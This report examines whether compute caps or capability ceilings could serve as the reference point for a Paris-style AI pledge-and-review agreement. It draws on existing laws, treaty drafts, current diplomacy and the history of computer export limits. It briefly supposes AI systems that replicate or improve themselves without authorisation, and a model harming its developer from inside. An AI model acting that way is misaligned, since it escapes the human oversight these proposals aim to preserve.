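# Compute Caps and Capability Ceilings as Yardsticks for Reviewing AI Pledges

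## What a stocktake needs from a reference point

Compute caps and capability ceilings are two proposed limits on AI development. A compute cap is the most computation anyone may use to train a model. A capability ceiling is a level of performance, general or in one dangerous field such as cyberattack, that no model may reach, either permanently or until developers meet stated conditions. A treaty could enforce either limit as a rule. A more modest use would be as a yardstick in an agreement where states choose their own commitments and then meet to judge whether these add up to enough.

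Diplomats call that second kind of agreement pledge-and-review, and the standard model is the 2015 *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its parties share the goal of holding warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts towards 1.5 °C, but each decides its own share of the work. Each party writes a "nationally determined contribution", which goes into a public registry, and every five years it must submit a new one that goes beyond the last. Members of the earlier Kyoto Protocol negotiated binding targets together, and Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits the looser Paris design with drawing in more countries.

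The review half is the global stocktake. Article 14, which Peeters (2021) comments on in *The Global Stocktake*, has the parties meet periodically "to assess the collective progress" towards the agreement's purpose and long-term goals. They do this in a facilitative manner and in light of the best available science, according to UNFCCC's *Illustration of mandates and provisions related to the Global Stocktake*. The parties therefore grade the pledges together rather than country by country, and the result informs the next round of pledges. C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025) counts 2025 as the end of the first full cycle. The stocktake cannot work without a reference point, meaning an agreed quantity with an agreed value for judging whether the pledges are enough.

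Several writers want to carry the design over to AI. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes a hybrid of imposed and freely chosen goals, starting from the finding that imposed goals do not widen participation and complete freedom in setting goals does not produce results. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* lists voluntary commitments, regular updates and reliable measurement among the features that made the climate model useful; of these, AI lacks reliable measurement.

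### The two candidates

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs improve, and this arithmetic is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) Training compute is the total number of operations that went into producing a model. It covers two main stages: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data, and post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions, reason and act. Inference compute is used whenever someone runs the finished model, including for the long reasoning that many current models do before they answer, and a cap on training compute does not limit it.

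Capability means which tasks a model can complete, how hard they are and how often it succeeds. More training compute generally brings more capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, and it rises as methods and data improve.

Existing proposals emphasize either compute or capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews recent treaty ideas and recommends a compute threshold above which development would have to meet further requirements. This is a compute trigger, which developers may exceed if they meet those requirements, whereas a compute cap may not be exceeded at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states its aim in terms of capability, proposing to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without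 catastrophic risk.

### Six tests

A quantity can serve as a reference point for a stocktake if the answer to each of these questions is yes, or close enough to yes.

1. Can states define the quantity in advance?
2. Can outsiders measure it?
3. Can reviewers compare it between parties?
4. Does it keep its meaning over time?
5. Does it track the danger?
6. Can reviewers judge national pledges against it?

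Parties must define the quantity being measured before anyone's model comes close to the limit, or the definition itself will become the subject of the dispute. For a compute cap, an operation is easy to define, but deciding which operations belong to a given model is harder. Parties must settle, for example, whether to count failed trial runs or the training of an older model whose outputs served as data for the new one. A capability ceiling needs a much longer definition, covering the tasks, the passing score, the tools the model may use, and how hard the testers must try to get a good performance out of it.

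A training run takes place inside a company's data centre, and the count of operations is in the company's own records. Capability is easier for outsiders to measure, at least in principle, because anyone with access to a model can test it without knowing how the developer trained it. But outsiders need that access early, because a finding that a model has crossed a ceiling is much less useful once the model is in general use.

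Under the Paris text, parties that account for their contributions must promote "transparency, accuracy, completeness, comparability and consistency" and avoid double counting. Compute looks strong on comparability because an operation is the same in any country, although chips perform operations at different levels of numerical precision and the parties would need a rule for converting them. Capability scores depend on the conditions of the test, including its language. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Two states that test the same model in their own languages could therefore file different numbers in good faith.

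A stocktake needs a reference point that keeps its meaning between reviews. Carbon dioxide emissions do this well because a tonne emitted in 2035 will add about as much warming as a tonne emitted in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency rises, however, the same training compute produces a more capable model each year, so an unchanged compute cap becomes looser. A capability level does not loosen in this way, but the tests used to measure it become outdated when models reach the top of the scale or the questions leak into their training data. The parties then have to replace the test and argue about whether the new score means the same as the old one.

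A stocktake needs a reference point that tracks danger. Compute predicts harm only through the capability it helps produce. Capability is more closely tied to harm, but it leaves out who has the model, what safeguards surround it and how many copies are running. Pearls and Irritations points out that proliferation is easy once developers have encoded a capability in software, so a model that stays just under a ceiling and spreads widely could be more dangerous than one that slightly exceeds it in a single guarded facility.

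### Ceilings and totals

The climate analogy fails most plainly on the sixth question, about pledges. In an invented example, three states, Arden, Brell and Corso, submit pledges in two successive rounds, measured in arbitrary units.

| | Arden | Brell | Corso | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 90 | 60 | 20 | 170 | 90 |
| Second round | 120 | 10 | 10 | 140 | 120 |

Suppose first that the numbers are annual emissions and that the three states have agreed to keep their total at or below 150. They miss this target in the first round, with a total of 170. They meet it in the second because Brell and Corso together cut 60 units and Arden added only 30.

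Now suppose the numbers are the largest training run each state will permit, and the agreed cap is 100. Both verdicts flip. In the first round no run exceeds 90, so the pledges are adequate, and the sum of 170 has no meaning. In the second round the sum has fallen, but Arden permits a run of 120, so the pledges are inadequate and would remain so even if Brell and Corso pledged zero. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the three pledges and *L* is the limit, reviewers of emissions check whether *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ *L*, while reviewers of a ceiling check whether max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) ≤ *L*. A capability ceiling works the same way, with the score of each state's most capable model in place of its largest run.

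Much of the Paris Agreement's machinery depends on adding up emissions across countries. Article 6 lets one party count emission reductions achieved in another, which makes sense when a tonne saved anywhere lowers the same total. Restraint under a ceiling cannot be transferred in this way, so Arden cannot buy Corso's unused room. The review also cannot avoid singling out a party. The parties to the climate treaty can conclude that the world is off course without naming anyone, but if they find that pledges exceed a ceiling, everybody in the room will know that the finding is about Arden. That makes it harder to keep the review facilitative in tone.

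A ceiling also changes the bookkeeping. If Arden and Brell each host half of a 160-unit training run, an emissions accountant would assign 80 units to each to avoid double counting. That method would hide a breach of any ceiling between 80 and 160 units. Reviewers have to either count all 160 units against both states or treat the model as the unit of account and then determine who is responsible for it.

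When reviewers add up many national inventories, independent measurement errors partly cancel. This doesn't happen with a ceiling, because the result depends only on the top model's measurement. When several models are close together near the limit, the highest measurement also tends to be too high, because the model that measures highest is often one whose score was overestimated.

Most states could pledge to stay under almost any plausible ceiling without giving anything up, because they train nothing near the frontier (the level of the most capable models). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. A review could therefore concentrate on very few countries,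 but it would need all of them to take part. A climate agreement, by contrast, still covers nearly all of the problem if it loses one mid-sized emitter.

If the world's total stock of AI chips were limited, states could pledge shares of the limit, trade them and add them up, and the Paris procedure would carry over almost unchanged. But a limit on the total would not cap the size of a single run. If the figures in the table are chips and the limit is 150, Arden's 120 in the second round is acceptable, and Arden may put all of them into one run. Even Corso's 10 chips could reach a very high operation count if they ran for long enough.

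If every state promises only to stay below an agreed ceiling, the stocktake only checks compliance. National pledges become informative when they describe how a state will stay below it: the reporting duties it will impose on its developers, the tests it will require before release, and the margin it will keep below the limit. Reviewers can then ask whether those measures would hold back the most advanced model in the most advanced state.

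### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

States have agreed on neither a compute cap nor a capability ceiling, and no body has a mandate to run a stocktake against one.

The broadest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a non-negotiating format for exchanging practices and reviewing the scientific panel's reports that does not draft binding treaties. The panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations, saying this would politicise its evidence. *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis leading the preparations.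 The mandate runs out after that session, as participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out, so a periodic review would need a longer one.

In a political declaration that the French presidency published on 9 November, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers agreed to establish a common framework and shared technical standards for evaluating frontier models. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats in one public repository, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported. That would make results easier to measure and compare, whatever number states might later choose. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November, according to President Macron's count in dpa-AFX's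 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung called the outcome a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

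Those two governments have their own channel for discussing AI. They held their first AI dialogue in September, within their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a standing dialogue and a line for warning each other of AI incidents; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He made no commitment to limit the technology's development, as World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* noted.

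Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Around the same time, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He had also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the American position is hard to determine.

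Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, thinks the US and China are unlikely to limit increasingly capable systems, because neither believes it can risk losing the race. But he suggests in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that common evaluation methods could help them agree on a threshold for offensive cyber capabilities. He notes that the AI safety framework China released in September supports international cooperation on such methods.

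## What laws and treaty drafts put a number on

Several governments specify amounts of training compute in their rules, but always as compute triggers, not caps. Only treaty drafts contain numerical prohibitions, and most texts that would prohibit a capability leave others to set the number.

### Compute triggers in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and to hand over the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a cluster of networked machines in one data centre also had to report it if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, fast enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. President Trump revoked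 the order in January 2025.

The order is no longer in force, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, names it as the inspiration for the high training thresholds in later American bills. The paper gives those thresholds in operations per second, the unit the order used in its rule for hardware, not its rule for models. The two units are easy to confuse, and in a treaty the mistake would limit how fast a developer computes instead of how much computing it does.

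California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. A distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability with far less computation, so a threshold based only on operations would not cover it.

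Both state laws bind only model developers, as CSIS points out. California's earlier SB 1047, which never became law, would also have bound the companies that provide computing power. That provision would have helped reviewers in a stocktake, who could have checked a developer's own count against the provider's records.

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the general triggers, 10²⁵ FLOP, but its legal test is capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Cumulative training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a model has them. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the provider has to test the model, reduce its risks,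 report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so regulators should use it to identify models that need a closer look, then use evaluations to decide what developers must do about them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) adds that any such threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. But the European capability line would be useless as a ceiling, because it is set at the level of the best existing models and rises whenever they improve, so it could never show that those models had become too capable.

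### Caps in treaty drafts

The main provision of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, would ban developing AI systems above a compute threshold agreed on by the parties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose threshold would trigger audits of the models and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable, which puts the proposal somewhere between an audit trigger and a cap.

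The November 2025 example agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of AI far more capable than people, has the fullest set of numbers. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must declare it and get approval in advance, and the governing body may monitor the run and pause it. People may keep using models that predate the agreement, whatever their size, and may post-train them up to the 10²³ limit. The parties can create exemptions, for example for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of thresholds.

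These limits are far below current practice. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and that two released models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much compute. The cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones, so a developer could use ninety times as much compute as the cap allows without coming under California's SB 53.

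The agreement also limits the hardware a site may hold without monitoring to the equivalent of about 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used data-centre chips. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and thinks inspectors might notice a run that long. That time implies about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, close to the H100's rated maximum for 16-bit numbers. Real training runs seldom reach half the rated speed, so the time would be more like four years, although using 8-bit numbers would double the rated speed.

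Those 16 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in a little over seven days at MIRI's rate. A site too small for monitoring could therefore enter the range that requires advance approval, and the governing body would depend on the operator to declare it. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot monitor clusters of this size reliably.

An October 2026 report on a "hardwired pause" puts the limit on types of chip instead of training runs. Inspectors would check what a site contains and would not need a record of each run. But such a rule, like a cap on the total stock of chips, would not limit the size of a single run, so reviewers could confirm that every party had kept its pledge and still not know how large the largest run was.

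| Text | Unit | Value | Effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Operations in training | Above 10²⁶; above 10²³ for mainly biological data | Triggers reporting | Companies developing the models |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Operations per second | 10²⁰ | Triggers reporting | Holders of computing clusters |
| EU AI Act | Cumulative FLOP in training | Above 10²⁵ | Triggers notification, testing and risk reduction | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU |
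| California SB 53 | Operations, including later modification | Above 10²⁶ | Triggers transparency and incident reports | Developers, with further duties above $500 million revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Operations in training | Above 10²⁶ | Triggers safety and reporting duties | Developers |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Training compute | For the parties to agree | Prohibits | Developers in member states |
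| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training compute | A threshold for oversight | Triggers audits, with power to pause | Developers in member states |
| MIRI agreement | FLOP in training | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibits | Everyone in member states |
| MIRI agreement | FLOP in post-training | Above 10²³ | Prohibits | Everyone in member states |
| MIRI agreement | FLOP in training | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Triggers advance approval and monitoring | Everyone in member states |
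| MIRI agreement | H100 equivalents at one site | More than about 16 | Prohibits unmonitored operation | Operators in member states |

Only the prohibitions could serve directly as a stocktake's reference point. The triggers would still help reviewers because they require developers to produce some of the information a stocktake would need.

### Lines drawn at a capability

More than 200 public figures and researchers signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable red lines backed by enforcement. One example from the organisers is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This describes a recognisable behaviour, which many calls for restraint don't do. But before a reviewer could apply it, somebody would have to decide whether a model that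 copies itself in one attempt out of fifty "can" replicate, and how much improvement is significant. Governments have a few weeks left to meet the deadline, and they don't yet have a text to vote on.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes two parts: a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and a temporary pause on advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. As described, the permanent ban depends on a comparison with people but doesn't specify which people or which tasks. Models already beat most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The threshold could vary widely depending on whether the standard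 is an average adult, the best specialist in each field or a whole research team. It is easier to tell when the temporary pause would end, since anyone can see whether Congress has passed a law.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier. The fifth includes a capability ceiling, under which the government would block new models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports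 that he prefers this to caps on computing power and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, but proposes no values for them.

Reviewers would need a capability score to tell whether a model had reached the threshold, and some measure of safety to tell whether the safeguards had improved correspondingly. Two states could agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether it was legal. On the same day, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and they made further progress depend on safeguards in the same way.

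The numbers in the plan's fourth principle are durations. According to Diario TI, a model much more capable than its predecessors could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to try a shorter wait itself, with 14 days between the end of training and the model's first use in such research. The company has also postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Reviewers can check waiting periods and postponements against dates in a company's records, and states could pledge them without any theory of intelligence. But the 60 to 90 days apply only to a model that is "much more capable", and deciding which models qualify requires the capability measure that the plan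 lacks.

According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short and would let the industry come dangerously close to the line. Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support a law based on it. He said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

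### The dispute over what to limit

MIRI would rather limit capability too, if that were possible. It objects that nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. A workable limit therefore has to apply to something people know before training. Developers can estimate training compute accurately before a run starts, so they are unlikely to cross a compute cap by accident, whereas they might accidentally cross a capability threshold. Outsiders can also monitor the chips.

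MIRI explains why it doesn't trust forecasts of capability as a way for developers to stop in time. Developers predict how a large training run will turn out using scaling laws, which are equations fitted to smaller runs. These equations predict cross-entropy loss, the average error a model makes when it guesses the next piece of text. To forecast danger from loss, someone must first show that a given loss goes with a given benchmark score, and then that the score goes with success at real tasks. The equations also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

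The same argument weakens MIRI's own number. If no one can predict what a training run of a given size will produce, then 10²⁴ FLOP can't be known to be safe. MIRI accepts this, and calls its thresholds a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. Because of this uncertainty, it sets the cap well below the frontier. MIRI acknowledges that if the cap is too low, the world would give up useful models that were never dangerous.

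To support the cap, the agreement would also control research into better algorithms, and monitors would let training runs use only methods that existed before it took effect. Compute would then track capability more closely, because better algorithms are the main reason the two diverge. A stocktake that borrowed the 10²⁴ FLOP figure without the research controls would have a much weaker limit. MIRI expects the cap to weaken somewhat even before the agreement starts. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and it imagines the agreement taking effect after one or two years. By then, a run at the cap could match the capability of a run that used 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI was writing.

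Research is also harder to check than chips, because an algorithm can be a few pages of text and a researcher can work on it in private. MIRI warns that research restrictions would become even harder to verify if AI able to do such research were widely available.

The case for capability thresholds starts from the view, held by Amodei, that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI: what safeguards they add, how carefully they train a model, whether they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. A count of operations doesn't measure any of this. A compute cap would stop careful and careless developers at the same point, while a conditional threshold lets the careful ones proceed and so gives companies a reason to work on safety. Compute can also miss real gains in ability, as MIRI acknowledges, and a developer can sometimes improve a model's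 results just by writing better software around it.

Amodei's framework partly addresses the objection about lateness. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and regulators could block training as well as release, according to Diario TI. Auditors would also simulate cyberattacks to see whether thieves could steal a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, as Deutscher reports. That reduces the danger from an existing model that should not get out, but does less about one that causes harm inside the company. An assessment at the start of training is also still the kind of forecast MIRI distrusts.

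Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, pushes the objection further. He criticises plans in which a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it fails to. Like MIRI, he uses the image of a car and a cliff, but his point holds even without fog, because a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may still find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. He also argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to say yes, so development would probably continue with their approval. His complaint about blocking only deployment doesn't apply to Amodei's plan, which also covers training. His complaint about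 auditors' judgement applies in full, because deciding whether there have been "corresponding improvements in safety" requires the same kind of judgement.

MIRI has the stronger position on timing. Reviewers can judge a state's pledge to cap the size of training runs before any run starts, but they can't check a pledge to stay under a capability ceiling until there is a model to test, unless forecasts improve a good deal. Supporters of capability thresholds have the better argument about what the measure means, and MIRI mostly grants it. Neither side has shown where its line should go. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and Amodei leaves his thresholds to an agency.

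Compute caps and capability ceilings can also work together. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, governments may control compute or anything else to meet a capability target. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would set thresholds on activities in automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and other resources elsewhere, for example to running existing models for customers. A stocktake could review how much compute each company had moved, but countries would first need to agree on which activities counted.

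### Objections to any limit

Some people want no ceiling on either compute or capability. President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and that China might close the gap, as InfoCom reports. IFP proposes slowing AI under certain conditions but warns against doing so lightly, since more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures. Opponents of a moratorium also say that governments do not pause most new technologies, so those who want to pause this one must show that the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Some of them fear enforcement more than AI, because a world body strong enough to hold every state to a limit indefinitely might become a permanent tyranny. Also, if chips and ideas accumulate while a cap is in force, capability could jump when it ends, leaving researchers little chance to study the models in between.

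MIRI's draft allows exemptions and continued use of existing models, which partly addresses the objection about lost benefits. The objection about enforcement remains, and it is strongest against agreements that rely on bans and inspections. A pledge-and-review agreement needs less central power, so it would do less to stop a state that ignored the limit.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* answers the objection about China more quantitatively. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models and methods, so they would have less to learn from if American developers slowed down. A cut in compute would also have a limited effect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute. If a step takes ten times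 the compute, a country that gave up half its compute would lose about three tenths of a step, since log₁₀ 2 is roughly 0.3. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. However, a Chinese delegation at a stocktake would hardly accept preserving an American lead as a reason to join.

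Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi reads the first reason as an argument against a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all relevant parties joined it. A shared reference point would be meant for that kind of joint pause. The other two reasons would still apply to it, and thezvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would notice in time that it couldn't.

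## How earlier numeric ceilings fared in arms and export control

Governments have set numeric limits on dangerous technology before. Technical progress made fixed American limits on computer exports outdated, and measurement error caused trouble for a Soviet-American limit on nuclear tests. The 2015 Iran deal combined several countable quantities into an estimate of how far Iran was from a bomb.

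### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has long required licences for exporting powerful computers, because buyers can use them to design weapons and break codes. In the 1990s regulators rated each machine in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and exporters needed a licence for anything above a set figure. The rating was calculated from the machine's design, without a test. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) traces how the figure rose over a decade. From October 1995, the table shows the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia; military buyers there had lower limits until August 2000.

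| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1992 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The limit rose mainly because ordinary computers kept catching up with it, and without the increases officials would have had to license exports of ordinary office computers. Most new desktop machines in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, ten to thirty times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

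The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how officials chose the new figures. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that they relied on industry forecasts for the August 2000 increase. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and the administration set the limit slightly above it, at 28,000. Officials raised the limit again in January 2002 in anticipation of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which industry representatives had told them would flood the market within months. GAO checked with the ten companies that the administration had named as producers and found that only Unisys was making the server (*Export Controls*, 2002).

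Commercial progress explains why the limit rose better than it explains each increase, because exporters wanted the limit raised before the market had made it unworkable. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a September 1998 report, found that China, Russia and India could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the restricted countries. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

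A given computing speed remained as useful to militaries as before. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. In a 2001 report cited by GAO, the Energy Department concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Officials still raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, and Defense Department staff told GAO that the choice was based on the market and what they thought they could control. Computers at or below the new limit met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

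Buyers could also get around the limit by linking small machines into a cluster. By 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit officials set in 2000. GAO judged the licensing system ineffective for that reason. The Defense Department replied in a 2001 analysis that a cluster did not match a stand-alone supercomputer, and experts agreed that clusters were harder to operate than to build. The department's objection is much weaker now that AI developers train their largest models on clusters.

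Checking exported machines was difficult too. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. American officials were supposed to inspect machines after delivery, but in China the government scheduled the visits, and about 700 checks were outstanding by January 2002.

The increases also strained relations with other exporters. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states, sets common export control limits by consensus. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, the other members' limit was still 28,000, so American companies could sell machines that their competitors needed a licence to export. The group agreed to the higher figure in December 2002, and the United States brought its general rules into line a year later, according to the notices collected in the Bureau of Industry and Security's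 *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

By then most specialists had lost confidence in MTOPS as a unit. A machine's rating depended heavily on its processors' clock speed and did not reflect how quickly it could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Government, industry and academic experts who met in December 1997 found that delivered machines could differ from their ratings by a factor of two. Counting processors instead, or adding memory and network speeds to the formula, raised new problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

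The United States adopted a replacement formula in 2006, after its Wassenaar partners had agreed to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips could by then do very fast for video and sound, so it overstated their scientific usefulness by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of cheap processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which officials considered far more important for national security.

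The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only floating-point operations on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others, and gives the result in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The new limit was 0.75 WT, equivalent to a peak rate of about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for a cluster of ordinary processors.

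Changing the unit also loosened the control. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers under strict conditions since the 2002 increase, and 28 of them would need no licence under the new rule. The auditors could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over the other values considered, because officials had not documented the steps. The threshold continued to rise, including after the Wassenaar meeting of December 2015 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). The unit is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes values for its server chips to help exporters comply.

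An AI compute cap could have the same problem with units. The 2006 reform stopped counting low-precision arithmetic because officials could learn little from it about scientific computing, but AI training now depends on it. Adjusted Peak Performance would therefore badly understate a modern AI chip's performance. Parties to a cap would need to choose a unit that fits how developers train models, and be ready to change it without making the limit stricter or looser.

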